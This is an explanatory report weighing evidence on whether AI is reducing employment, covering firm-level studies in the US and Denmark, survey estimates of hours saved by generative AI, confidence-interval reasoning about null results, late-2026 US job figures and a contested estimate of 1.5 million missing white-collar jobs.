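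The example is US employers between 1982 and 1998, as computers spread through offices. Firms in their first year added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost about 0.96 million on balance. By 1998, firms that had started in 1978 or later employed 42% of workers. This shows how important new firms are, but it doesn't show that computers created the jobs. A firm in its first year can only add jobs, so the contribution of new firms would be positive in any period.

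The comparison of industries is more relevant. By 1982, industries more exposed to automation had clearly lost more jobs at their older firms. By 1998, they seemed to have gained more jobs at newer firms, but that estimate was smaller than its margin of error, so the later gains are much less well established than the early losses.

In Esposito and Zhang's theoretical model, a sudden improvement in AI cuts paid hours by 4.6% at once. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours fall by only about a quarter of a per cent and recover after about seven years. The recovery depends partly on the model's assumption that people can always work as many hours as they want at the going wage, which rules out involuntary unemployment.

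US data up to the first quarter of 2026 show no relationship between AI exposure and job creation or losses. Esposito and Zhang's model predicts this when adoption is gradual, but they acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had no effect. Other studies they cite found that business formation rose by 10% to 20% in industries where AI can do much of a founder's work. Those studies count applications and registrations, and many registered businesses never hire anyone.

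### From Danish firms to Danish employment

The Danish central bank's study is one of the few that extend findings from individual firms to the whole economy. The shortfall that Bonin and colleagues found came entirely from small firms that had adopted the technology, which employ too few people to affect the national total.

If the small firms that adopted AI in 2023 employed 2% of a country's workers, the 15% shortfall in their employment would lower national employment by only 0.3%, and by less if some of the people they didn't hire found other jobs. The national effect could grow if firms that adopted AI later develop a similar shortfall.

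Employment also fell in Danish industries with high AI exposure. Bonin and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the relationship between exposure and falling employment to adopters shrinking more than other firms in the same industry, and the rest to exposed industries having more firms that were shrinking whether or not they used AI. If employment in an exposed industry fell by 4% relative to a less exposed one, adoption would account for about one percentage point of the fall.

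That quarter may not be an effect of AI, since adopters may have grown more slowly for other reasons. AI may also have contributed to the other three quarters. A translation agency that doesn't use AI may still shrink because its customers now translate documents with a chatbot, and a small insurer may lose business to a competitor that uses AI. The split is still a strong reason not to attribute the whole decline in an exposed industry to the firms that adopted AI.

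### Hours saved across the US workforce

Another way to estimate the possible effect on employment is to look at how much working time AI saves nationally. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* is a quarterly series based on a survey of US adults aged 18 to 64. Workers who used generative AI for their job in the previous week estimate how many more hours the same work would have taken without it, and workers who didn't use it are counted as saving no time.

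The estimated time saved by generative AI rose from 1.6% of all work hours in early 2025 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2% of workers used it for their job in a given week by then, up from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024. Workers used it during 6.3% of all work hours, so an hour of use saved about 21 minutes.

Most of the growth seems to come from more people using AI. If users work average hours, a saving of 2.2% across the workforce means each user saves about 5.6% of their time, or a little over two hours in a 40-hour week. This is close to the 5.4% that *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reported in February 2025.

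If employers used all the saved time to reduce employment, there would be 2.2 million fewer jobs for every 100 million workers. The true saving could be smaller, because workers often overestimate how much time AI saves them, as METR's trial of software developers showed. It could also be larger, because the survey asks only about AI that workers use themselves and so probably misses much of the automation in operational work. For example, if an AI agent closes a claim without a person, no handler can report the time saved.

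### What a finding of no effect can rule out

An employment study could miss a saving as small as 2.2%. When a study finds no clear effect, it rules out only the effects outside its confidence interval, which may still include large effects.

Many of these studies compare occupations by AI exposure, which is only a rough guide to how much workers use AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that exposure scores explain only about half of the variation in AI use across workers. This mismatch makes any effect harder to detect, as misclassified firms do in studies of adopters.

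The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, tracks employment in occupations with high AI exposure. In the version Meng and Chen examined, which used data up to the first quarter of 2026, the Lab compared these occupations with a weighted mix of others and found no clear difference. Meng and Chen made a similar comparison with CPS data. From early 2022 to early 2026, employment in the exposed occupations grew by about 1% relative to less exposed ones, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 8%.

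To interpret that interval, they assume that

**fall in employment ≈ response × share of work time spent with AI**

where employment is in logarithms. A response of zero means that AI has no effect on jobs. Over the period they studied, workers reported saving about 0.36 hours for each hour they spent with AI, so a response of 0.36 would mean that employers turned every saved hour into lower employment. Meng and Chen call this full conversion.

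The data are consistent with any response up to 0.39, so they don't rule out full conversion. The calculation implies that people in the exposed occupations spend about 13 percentage points more of their time with AI. Full conversion would then reduce their relative employment by about 4.6%, just inside the limit of 5%.

The best single estimate is a slight rise in employment, and the result is also consistent with no effect, so it isn't evidence that full conversion happened. The data are evidence against much larger effects, such as a 10% relative fall in employment in exposed occupations, provided nothing else was raising employment in those occupations.

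Meng and Chen's calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Time spent with AI rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure score.
- Employment responds in the same way in every occupation.
- The mix of occupations within each group stays the same.
- AI in exposed occupations doesn't affect employment in the others, for example by pushing people into them.
- No other trend affects exposed and less exposed occupations differently.
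- The workers in the AI survey resemble those in the employment data.

The first assumption looks doubtful. Across 22 broad groups of occupations, time spent with AI rose with exposure only about a quarter as steeply as Meng and Chen assume. That estimate is imprecise, and broad groups can hide differences between occupations. If the estimate is right, full conversion would reduce relative employment in exposed occupations by only about 1%, which would be very hard to detect.

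The result was also close enough to change with the number of times Meng and Chen resampled their data to estimate the confidence interval. One version of the analysis, which accounted for earlier employment trends, ruled out full conversion with 499 samples but not with almost two million. They had also chosen some of their methods after seeing the results. A second comparison, based on a design by the Stanford economist Bharat Chandar, was less precise and allowed a response of up to 0.45, above the 0.35 that would mean full conversion.

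More precise employment data would help, but researchers also need to know how many hours people in each occupation spend using AI. Without that, they can't tell whether a finding of no effect means that employers kept their staff even though AI saved time, or that AI saved little time.

### US hiring in late 2026

US employers were hiring little in late 2026, but they were also dismissing few people. Irwin (2026) reports the government's figures for October in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*.

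| October 2026 | Share |
|---|---:|
| Job openings | 4.6% |
| Hires | 3.4% |
| People who quit | 2.1% |
| Layoffs and discharges | 1.0% |

Quits and layoffs were about 3.1% of employment that month, so most hiring only replaced workers who had left. A low hiring rate may therefore reflect fewer quits rather than less need for labour.

US job openings rose by 214,000 in October, to 7.7 million, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026). Openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, but fell in the rest of the economy. These increases count against the view that AI has already ended hiring in office work. But they cover only one month, and the figures don't show how many of the openings were for jobs exposed to AI.

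Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports a weaker November, when the number of jobs fell by 6,000 although analysts had expected a rise of about 90,000. Revisions also removed 78,000 jobs from the September and October figures. The losses were mainly outside office work, with leisure and hospitality losing 31,000 jobs, transport and warehousing 13,000, and government 12,000. Manufacturing gained 13,000, helped by heavy investment in AI.

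The unemployment rate nevertheless fell to 4.0%, because the labour force (people who have a job or are looking for one) shrank by about 178,000, and by 1 million over the year. Economists interpreted these figures differently. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thought the economy was close to full employment and running out of workers to hire. Andrew Husby of the bank BNP Paribas expected productivity growth to make up for slow job growth. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called the report "shockingly weak" and described the labour market as "low hire, low fire".

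Wages are a partial test of whether employers are short of workers, because a shortage should make pay rise quickly. Pay rose by 3% over the year, less than inflation of 3.7%, and Long noted that wage growth was the slowest in more than five years. This fits weak demand for workers, but unemployment was low and openings were rising, as they would be in a shortage, so both may be contributing.

### The argument that 1.5 million jobs are missing

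The Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US, co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, argue in a report that AI has reduced hiring nationally (summarised in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The US had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, but would have had 33.4 million if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. The researchers conclude that the gap comes from people never being hired rather than from layoffs.

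About 700,000 of the missing 1.5 million jobs disappeared after April 2023. The other 800,000 were never created, so counting them as missing depends entirely on the assumed trend. If trend growth had been half a percentage point a year slower after 2019, the expected number of jobs would be about 1.1 million lower and most of the gap would disappear. A shrinking labour force is one reason to expect slower growth.

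The gap also doesn't measure how many people are out of work. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs after April 2023, so total employment rose by about 3.7 million. Some of the people who would have taken white-collar jobs are probably working elsewhere.

The national figures on saved time allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap AI could explain. If white-collar workers saved 2.2% of their hours, like the average worker, and employers turned all of that time into fewer jobs, about 700,000 jobs would disappear. If workers saved twice as much, the loss would be about 1.4 million, close to the whole gap. AI could therefore be a major cause, but only if employers turned nearly all the saved time into fewer jobs, and most firms in surveys report no effect on employment. Automation that workers don't report could add to the total.

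The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of pandemic-era overhiring may also have contributed. Immigration and trade policy are other possible causes, and each cause would produce a somewhat different pattern.

| Explanation | Expected pattern | What the figures show |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves labour | Weak hiring mainly in exposed work | White-collar jobs fell while others grew, but openings in finance jumped in October |
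| High interest rates | Weak hiring where firms or customers borrow heavily, such as construction | Construction added 8,000 jobs in November |
| End of pandemic overhiring | A fall that stops once staffing returns to normal | White-collar employment is below its pre-pandemic trend |
| Lower immigration | A smaller labour force, low unemployment and unfilled jobs | All three fit, but slow wage growth does not |
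| Tariffs | Weak hiring in manufacturing, retail and transport | Retail and transport lost jobs in November, but manufacturing gained |

None of these comparisons is decisive. Data centres may be driving growth in construction despite high interest rates, and one month's figures for an industry are often revised. Interest rates probably still matter. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) lists them, along with inflation, as reasons for employers to slow hiring.

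Lower immigration could explain slow growth in total employment without any fall in the demand for labour. It explains the missing white-collar jobs less well, because a general shortage of workers would also have made it harder for the rest of the economy to add 4.4 million jobs. Overhiring explains the white-collar decline better, at least at first, since many of these employers expanded quickly during the pandemic. But this explanation becomes less convincing the longer employment stays below the old trend, unless that trend was already too steep.
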